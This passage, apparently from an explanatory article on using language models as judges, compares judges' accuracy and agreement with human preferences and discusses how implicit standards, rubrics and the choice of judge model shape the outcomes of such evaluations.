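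| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

Across the 21 judges, accuracy on objective questions ranged from 65% to 96%, while agreement with people's preferences stayed between 79% and 85%. The two sets have different formats, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy varied much more than agreement did. One likely reason is that people disagree with each other, and no model can match everyone's preferences when they conflict. According to Yagubyan, human judges on MT-Bench agreed with one another 81% of the time.

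A better model doesn't settle whose standard to use for tasks without a checkable goal. In the writing task, the researchers chose coherence as the aim, GPT-4's default character probably determined most of the rest of the standard, and chance decided some close votes. The program applied the resulting standard even though nobody had written it down.

Designers can spell out more of the standard. Chae and colleagues had judges score originality, coherence and two other qualities, and described what the lowest and highest scores meant. This lets the prompt writer decide some of what would otherwise be left to the model, but the model still has to interpret the descriptions. One of Chang and colleagues' tests of kindness depends on whether an answer shows genuine caring or only performs concern, and they point out that reasonable judges could disagree about that.

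Running the votes again with a different model gives a rough measure of how much the choice depends on the evaluator. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of questions. If they agreed equally often on each of two successive choices, such as the plan and the passage in the writing task, they would agree on both only about 58% of the time. Many real tasks combine criteria that anyone can check with matters of taste. Anyone can check whether a web agent has found the cheapest red Toyota, but if the user asks for a nice one, the agent's scores must also include a judgment about which cars are nice.
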